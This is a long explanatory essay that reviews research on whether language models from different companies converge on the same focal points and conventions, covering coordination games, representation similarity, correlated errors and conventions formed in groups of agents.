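A high coordination score does not show that models choose the same focal points as people. When asked to choose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favoured Florida and scored 2.88. The models tended to choose whichever place was listed first, until Aharon and colleagues advised them to choose the option most unlike the others. They then nearly always chose Ontario, the only place outside the United States, and scored 2.86. The two groups coordinated almost equally well, but a person paired with a model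 would rarely have matched.

To see which features guided these choices, the researchers had GPT-5.2 sort the answers by whether the chosen option was unique, extreme, central or the only one lacking some property. In Nottingham, people's choices fell into most of these groups, but GPT-oss-120B, the larger of the two GPT-oss models, concentrated on central options. Adding its answers to people's lowered the normalised index for coordinating by 0.54 in Amsterdam and by 0.87 in Nottingham.

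Telling the models in the prompt that they came from Nottingham or Amsterdam, and that their partner was a human from the same place, reduced this gap. Nearly all the models then chose Saturday night, raising the score on that question to 4.74. Qwen's average coordination score on the Amsterdam questions rose from 1.92 to 2.80. The gains on the Nottingham questions were smaller, and the cultural prompt didn't help with the question about Florida. A different prompt, which listed and ranked the four kinds of salient option, lowered Llama's Nottingham score from 2.50 to 2.05.

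The cultural prompt works partly by giving every model the same frame. Someone still has to choose the city and tell all the models about it, so the improvement is better evidence of how a shared instruction affects the models than of what they would do by default.

Newer models can also disagree about salience. In another part of the study, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were given 65 maps showing where searchers had found missing hikers. They judged whether each spot was a plausible place to search, based on features such as trail junctions and shorelines. GPT-5.5 rated 36 spots plausible and Gemini 19, so they disagreed about at least 17.

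### Five models from five companies

*Can LLMs Coordinate?*, an informal experiment on the forum LessWrong, tested only whether models from different companies gave the same answers. It gave 75 short prompts to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model was told that it was playing with other AI models and would earn a point for each one that gave exactly the same answer.

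GPT-5 did best, averaging 1.84 matches out of a possible 4, and Gemini did worst with 1.64. The average for all five was about 1.72, so two models from different companies matched about 43% of the time. Each model answered each prompt only once, so copies of the same model could not inflate the result.

All five named 7 as a number between 1 and 10. All five also gave "pond" for a minor lake, which is more impressive because it is a less obvious answer. Four gave Springfield as a minor American town, and four gave the linguist Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as an unusual phrase.

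The models did not all give the same answer to other prompts that looked easy, such as "a moon" and "an island". Grok answered "Grok" when asked for an AI model, much as someone born on the 23rd might choose 23. It also answered "llama" when asked for an animal, while the others said "dog" or "cat". For "a rich man", the five answers included "a poor man", "nothing" and the title of a song. One commenter suspected that the models had misunderstood the task. The author, who had read some of their reasoning, thought they understood it and were struggling to find an obvious answer.

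Requiring identical text made some prompts harder than necessary. When asked for the funniest joke, DeepSeek and Grok both tried to reproduce the same joke of more than 400 characters and narrowly failed to match. No people took the test, so it is hard to judge whether 43% is good. One commenter expected to do much worse than any of the models.

### Habit or reasoning about the partner

Another commenter argued that the matches came from a shared bias, with the models repeating common patterns instead of thinking about one another. The author replied by quoting Claude's reasoning, in which it looked for a "Schelling point answer" although the prompt had not used that term. This shows that Claude recognised the kind of problem it faced, but not that this changed its answer, since all five models might have said 7 without reasoning about the game.

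To separate the two explanations, the author suggested giving the models the same prompts without telling them to match. Any agreement that remains is habit, and any further agreement when they are told to match must come from the instruction.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, ran this control on 16 models and 301 people. They used 12 open-ended requests, such as "name a city" or "name a colour". Some participants had only to give a valid answer, others had to match a partner, and a third group had to give a different answer from their partner. Each model answered each request 50 times under each instruction. The table gives the probability that two answers agreed:

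| | Just answer | Match | Differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Both explanations are partly right. Different models agreed 37% of the time without being told to match, which is more often than people did when they were trying to match. Telling the models to match raised their agreement by 16 percentage points, about as much as it raised people's.

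Some answers became much more common when the models had to match. The number 1 made up only 5.8% of their answers when they just had to name a positive number, but 78.8% when they had to match. The letter E went from the fifth most common answer to about half of all answers. Pure habit would have produced the same answers under both instructions. People in Mehta, Starmer and Sugden's experiment also switched to 1 when they tried to match.

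Pairs of models that agreed more when just answering still tended to agree more when trying to match. In Aharon and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, the instruction to coordinate made even less difference to models. Llama's score in Nottingham rose only from 2.21 for picking to 2.50 for coordinating, while people's rose from 1.20 to 2.18.

Copies of a model can match very well just by answering out of habit. Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice*, an informal experiment from November 2026, asked 40 fresh copies of one Claude model for a number from 1 to 100, and all 40 said 37. Trying to match can make copies agree less. In Ballestero and colleagues' study, one Claude model agreed with itself 89% of the time when just answering and 79% when it had to match.

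It is less clear that the models reason about their particular partner. Ballestero and colleagues told some models that they were playing with an identical copy and others that they were playing with "another person". This changed what the models wrote about the partner but, on average, had little effect on their answers. A general idea of what counts as an obvious answer would explain both the switch to 1 and the small effect of the partner's identity.

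In this experiment, different models agreed 53% of the time, compared with 72% for copies of the same model. Agreement about half the time would be of little use for an emergency rendezvous. The 53% figure also probably overstates how often systems from independent builders would agree, since several of the 16 models came from the same company.

### When the code is arbitrary

The questions so far used familiar words, which help players coordinate. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, studied games in which the words help less. One was the version of the cat-and-dog game in which Alice can either secure 5 points by showing Bob the pet, or signal with a light and gain or lose 10. The models were told in their prompts that they would play with independently developed partners and should aim for a high score with them.

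In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then reasoned that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, wrote that the natural convention was for "on" to mean dog. Each used a pattern that could guide a choice, but they chose opposite codes and together lost 10 points.

The researchers also had models write programs that covered both roles, and then paired Alice from one program with Bob from another:

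| Where the two players came from | Average score |
|---|---|
| The same program | 9.75 |
| Two programs by the same model | 2.41 |
| Programs by different models | −0.51 |

These models showed the same pattern as the self-play agents, even though nobody had trained them on the game and the prompt had warned them about strangers. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each nearly always used the same code across their own programs. Claude Opus 4.5 did not, and two of its programs averaged −7.5 when paired with each other.

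Many programs assigned signals by putting the words in order, but they disagreed about the order because some treated "on" as the first of the two signals while others read off and on as 0 and 1. Alphabetical order would not be safe either, because players with descriptions in different languages could sort the pets in opposite ways. In German, for example, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). Agents that can interact often build a common vocabulary, but *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Price et al., 2026) reports that independent populations settle on different conventions.

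Shared labels can be enough for coordination when they suggest only one order. In a two-player version of Tiny Hanabi, the first player can signal card 1 or 2 by choosing action A or C. Programs written by different language models averaged 9.53 out of 10, because nearly all of them paired A with 1 and C with 2. Training methods that treat this code and its reverse as interchangeable would take a safe option worth 8. So language models can beat the best of those methods at coordinating with strangers when the labels are helpful and everyone sees the same ones.

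The same habit hurt them in a version where only the reverse code, A for 2 and C for 1, could earn 10 points every time. Some programs followed the payoffs and others followed the alphabet, and programs by different models averaged 6.48 points. Models also split when one lever paid 1.01 and another had a big red arrow pointing at it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, though either rule would work if both players used it.

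Results from longer games are mixed. In Ramesh and colleagues' Hanabi experiments, teams that combined two models scored between the teams that used only one of them. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025) also found no gap between self-play and cross-play among language models in Decrypto, a word game in which one player gives hints that a teammate must decode. Teams that combined a language model with Word2Vec, a much older system that represents words as lists of numbers, had more misunderstandings than teams made up only of language models or only of Word2Vec. In a small version of Hanabi, however, Hayler and colleagues traced most failures to mismatched assumptions. For example, the player receiving a hint might assume that every hinted card should be played, when the player giving the hint did not mean that.

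Partners can more easily interpret word hints the same way because words have meanings outside the game. A model can work out that "wave" suggests the sea without any prior agreement with its partner, but it can't learn from reading what a light bulb is meant to indicate about a cat.

Hayler and colleagues largely solved the cat-and-dog game with a short written instruction to avoid any signalling convention that could be swapped for an equivalent one. In a test with GPT-5.2, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, pairs of different models averaged about 2.9 points without the instruction and exactly 5 with it. However, the instruction can lower scores when players have time to establish a code. In a ten-round version of the game, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points when paired with itself, but with the instruction it showed the answer every round and scored 50.

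### Whether more capability helps

If intelligence brings convergence, larger models and models that reason for longer should match more often. Aharon and colleagues found that size helped more consistently than reasoning. Their clearest comparison used the Bargaining Table, a mixed-motive game in which two players separately decide which of them should get each disc. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disc's value, and if they don't, both lose a fifth of it. The researchers paired GPT-oss models with students' recorded choices.

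The human side averaged 18.8 points with the 20-billion-parameter model (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network) and 32.0 with the 120-billion-parameter model. The models' own scores stayed at about 28.5, so nearly all the gain from the larger model went to the human side.

The larger model and its human partners together earned about 61 points, compared with 51 for two people. When a simple rule that gives each disc to the nearer player took the model's place, the total was about 66. Coordinating well here seems to depend on finding the rule people expect, and a player can follow that rule without being clever.

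Longer reasoning made no clear difference in this game. On the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions, it didn't reliably help and sometimes made the scores worse. GPT-oss-120B often wrote increasingly elaborate justifications and then chose arbitrarily, for example by taking the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled. Ballestero and colleagues found that models built to reason step by step matched about as often as other models, but were better at giving different answers when that was the aim.

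The cat-and-dog game should be kinder to capable reasoners, because strangers do have a best move there, which is to show Bob the pet. Hayler and colleagues measured how often newer models did so at three levels of reasoning effort:

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning greatly improved Claude Opus 5's choices, which is the best evidence in these experiments that it can help. Yet the older GPT-5.2 showed the pet about 75% of the time, far more often than its more capable successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3-14B, a small model, nearly always showed the pet, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever pet it saw. More reasoning lowered GPT-5 mini's average score from 3.23 to 0.86, because the model more often invented a convention and assumed that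 its partner would adopt it too.

GPT-5.2 made the same mistake when told that its partner was an identical copy. It then showed the pet only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the light for both cats and dogs, so the signal meant nothing. It seems to have assumed that a copy would find the same code natural, without checking whether it would use that code for the other pet too. Hofstadter's argument requires players to work out what they would all do, and the model hadn't done this even for itself.

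These results count against the idea that capability reliably produces convergence, at least over the range of models researchers have tested. They don't rule out the narrower claim that better reasoners will more often find the best move for strangers when there is one. Claude Opus 5 fits that claim, but GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't.

When several answers are equally good, extra knowledge can make matching harder, as sharper eyesight could in Bacharach's theory. When GPT-oss-120B reasoned at length about what year someone from Nottingham would choose, it often picked 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the football league, instead of 2000.

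## What shared training data does and does not make common

GPT-oss-120B could pick 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the title, only because people had written about it. Language models get much of their sense of what is salient from human text, and rival companies train on much of the same text. That text reflects the habit of counting in tens, the fame of the Eiffel Tower and many other things people use to coordinate. Models trained on it should inherit the same conventions and therefore the same focal points. If so, independently built systems could coordinate by default, without exceptional reasoning.

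This argument relies on an inference from what models have learned to what they will choose, and that inference can fail in many ways. Two Parisians may have nearly the same mental map of the city and recommend the same sights to tourists, yet one may wait for a stranger at the Eiffel Tower and the other in front of Notre-Dame. Likewise, two models may have similar internal representations, or give similar answers to ordinary requests, and still choose differently when they need to match.

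### Similar representations

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its representation of that input. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, images and text are shadows of the same reality, and networks learn about that reality from them.

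Two networks may use lists of different lengths and arrange them differently, so the numbers themselves are hard to compare. Huh and colleagues instead compared which inputs each network treats as similar. They took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, gave the images to vision models and gave the captions to language models. For each captioned image $i$, let $A_i$ be the $k$ others that the vision model places nearest to it, and $B_i$ the $k$ that the language model places nearest. The agreement between the models is

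$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|A_i \cap B_i|}{k},$$

the average share of neighbours they have in common. With $k = 10$, a lighthouse whose two sets of neighbours have three members in common contributes 0.3.

Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 for neighbours chosen at random. The models clearly have something in common, but more than eight in ten of their neighbours differ.

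Huh and colleagues offer three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few tasks, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks favour simple solutions. The researchers also compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that the measurements can make larger networks look more alike just because they are larger. Some measures give unrelated representations a positive score if the list of numbers representing each input is long compared with the number of inputs. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, so networks with more layers have more chances of a close match by luck.

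Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the data so that captions no longer belonged to their images, and counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled data could produce. The correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of overall structure, but stayed at about 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. The models' representations became more similar in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. The contrast is hard to interpret because the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out.

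Even the agreement about neighbours may be rough. A car's nearest neighbours in a sample of 1,024 images may not be very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) searched for neighbours among 15 million items instead, and the agreement score for one pair, a vision model and a language model, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, a vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while a language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored much higher on the larger collections, between 0.35 and 0.62. Koepke and colleagues also found that, among recent language models, agreement with vision models no longer rises with scores on reasoning tests.

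Language models are very similar to one another on some measures. Koepke and colleagues found that six models' orderings of items within a category correlated at 0.94 to 0.98, even across model families. Shared data may not explain all of this similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models, whose weights are still random, had a similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so training made them less similar. The similarity that remained was mostly in the layers that process the input, before those that determine the answer.

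Researchers still disagree about what this similarity means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the claim that they converge on an underlying reality. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), similar internal structures are not enough to show that two models represent the same things.

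This dispute matters less for coordination than it might seem. Two models with identical and perfectly accurate representations of the numbers from 1 to 100 would both place 49 and 51 next to 50, but those distances don't make 50 the number to choose. Similar representations give models something like the same frame in Bacharach's sense, but they still need the same rule for choosing within it. Aharon and colleagues' models presumably all knew that Ontario was outside the United States, but they needed a hint to settle on it.

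### Similar answers

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots. They used a program to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between two different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

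High scores like these are hard to interpret without a baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even if they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Much of the similarity comes from answering the same question in the same style. Some of the effect remains, since pairs of answers by the same model in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

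Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average. If each model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if the answers carried no trace of which model had written them, the 50 would come from about 22 models, well above the eight observed.

It would help to know how similar people's answers are. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to measure this, but abandoned it as a comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

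The best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave it to 15 newer models, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, so the models seem to have inherited it from human text. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested. Across the topics, the most common idea made up 48% of classifiable answers, and at that rate two answers would both use it only about 23% of the time. Asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery reduced the most common idea's share to about 35%, so even this much agreement depends on the wording of the request.

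Agreement on wrong answers is more revealing in one respect, because correctness can't explain it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
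|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often on their mistakes, as did models with the same basic architecture on the Hugging Face leaderboard. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong option 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two, but such a close match looks more like the result of an undisclosed connection than independent convergence.

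More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This is the most promising evidence so far that capability itself makes models alike, but there are other possible explanations. Accurate models get only the harder questions wrong, and those may have one especially tempting wrong option. If some of the official answers are mistaken, accurate models would also give the same correct answers and be marked wrong together. And the more accurate models have probably read more of the same text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of capability from that of shared training data.

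The tasks in both studies called for good writing or correct answers and gave the models no reason to match each other. Ballestero and colleagues' experiment suggests that models' habits on such tasks account for much of their success when matching is the goal, but that models are still far from reliable at it.

### Conventions that form through practice

If models inherited a complete set of conventions, groups of them should settle new coordination problems in the same way. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 copies of one model play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten, shuffled separately for each agent. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five interactions but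 was not told that it belonged to a group.

The groups soon agreed on a single letter. A simpler version, with copies of Llama 3.1 and only the letters Q and M, shows how:

1. In their first interaction, agents choose almost evenly, with 50.8% picking M.
2. An agent that has just matched nearly always repeats its letter (99.4% of the time), and one that has just failed nearly always switches (97.3%).
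3. By the third interaction, a slight preference appears. An agent that has failed with M and then with Q goes back to M 85% of the time, but one that has failed with Q and then with M goes back to Q only 45% of the time. Overall, about 56% now choose M.
4. Agents meet M more often, so those who say M succeed more often and keep saying it, until M usually takes over the whole group.

This preference appears only after agents have had mixed experiences, so a test of single agents with no memory would have missed it. The preference also occurred in models without fine-tuning.

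Groups of agents that could choose any letter of the alphabet settled on A, which individual agents already strongly preferred. In the game with ten letters, which left out A, the favourites differed between models. Even groups of the same model didn't always choose the same letter. Their training was identical, so the differences must have come from chance meetings between agents.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) examined how the result depends on group size. They calculated how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words after every possible recent history, which let them simulate groups far too large to run with the models themselves. They tested 11 pairs of words, most with a social meaning.

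Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes created one where they had none, and could also reverse one. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Single agents of all four models leaned nearly identically when choosing between "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his".

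In larger groups, luck mattered less. When groups of GPT-4o agents had to agree on "White" or "African", the share that settled on "African" rose with their size:

| Agents in the group | Groups settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few early matches can decide the result in a small group, but in a large group these chance effects cancel out and a slight but consistent preference determines the result. The group size at which chance stopped mattering ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few large Llama groups never reached agreement.

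Critch expected the most common answer to be easier to predict in a larger population. That holds here, but only for someone who knows which model the population consists of. Suppose another model leaned towards "White" exactly as strongly as GPT-4o leans towards "African". Two groups of ten, one of each model, would settle on the same word about 40% of the time ($2 \times 0.72 \times 0.28$). Two groups of a hundred would do so only about 4% of the time, because larger groups would settle more consistently on the word their own model favours.

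Each group in both studies consisted of copies of a single model. Flint and colleagues leave groups that mix different models to future work. Such groups might well settle on a common word, but only through repeated interaction.

### Talking to another company's model

Models that can talk to each other have an even easier task, because they can explain their conventions. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on small mazes, first alone and then with a copy of themselves, and also paired some with other models. In pairs, each model saw a map with about half the squares hidden. The two had to agree on every move, but could talk however they liked. The score is roughly the share of the distance to the goal that the models covered, so 1 means they solved the maze.

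Nearly all the models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. Mixed pairs did better than copies in some cases and worse in others:

| Model A | Model B | Two copies of A | Two copies of B | A and B, A starts | A and B, B starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| o3 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

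A common origin did help in one way, in that the odds of any disagreement during a conversation were 40% lower between copies of the same model than between different models.

Shared training data did not guarantee a common convention. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first wrote each square's position as row then column, but the second assumed column then row. The first therefore used (1,2) for the square to the right of the start, while the second took it to mean the square below. They didn't notice the mismatch at first because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either notation. The first copy eventually accepted that an open square on its own map was a wall.

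This is a general weakness of the argument from shared text, because training on the same text gives models a common set of conventions but often no common way to choose between them. People write coordinates both ways, so a model trained on their writing learns both conventions and may use either. The same text also contains reasons to choose the only prime year and reasons to choose the roundest one.

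A single message can establish a shared coordinate convention. When o3 opened the conversation, it typically stated that it was counting from the top left and writing the row first. Two copies of GPT-4.1 mini scored much higher when o3 wrote the opening message for one of them. Strong models could also copy weaker models' bad habits. After a vague opening by GPT-4.1 mini, o3 partly imitated its style and no longer tried to establish a shared description of the whole maze. These effects help explain why it matters which model starts.

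### A common history

The language models in these studies all learned from human writing. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim to build systems that reason like people, and that popular hardware favours some designs over others. These pressures could make today's systems similar even if very different kinds of intelligence are possible. When two models both compare time to a river, they are drawing on a human tradition that includes Heraclitus. Even a highly capable reasoner from a planet without rivers would have no reason to make the same comparison.

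Researchers would need equally capable systems with different histories to show that capability leads to the same conventions regardless of history. Comparing vision models, which learn from pixels, with language models, which learn from words, is a small step in that direction. Koepke and colleagues found that the two agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently, and that giving the language models longer captions closed only part of the gap. Many focal points depend on such details. The two kinds of training data are also not very independent, because people took the photographs and wrote the captions.

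Today's overlap may change as companies train models on more model-written text and use more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of having it imitate text. If companies train on one another's outputs, their models should become more alike, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that this may already explain some of the similarity they found. If each company trains mainly on its own models' outputs, small quirks could instead grow into larger differences between companies' models, much as slight preferences grew into different conventions in the naming games.

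The effect of reinforcement learning probably depends on what it rewards. Rewarding correct proofs or working programs should make models agree more about what is correct, but it doesn't steer them toward the same choice among equally good answers. Training copies together on cooperative tasks could make them worse at coordinating with unfamiliar partners, since the Hanabi agents trained this way developed codes that such partners misread.

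The available evidence is indirect. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback gave less varied answers. This makes each model more consistent, but it helps two models match only if they narrow towards the same answers. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) concludes that the training procedure and objective determine which similarities independently trained models reliably share. If that also holds for conventions, models will keep much of their overlap when companies copy one another's methods and lose some of it when those methods diverge. A direct test would count a model's matches with other companies' models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, but nobody seems to have published one.
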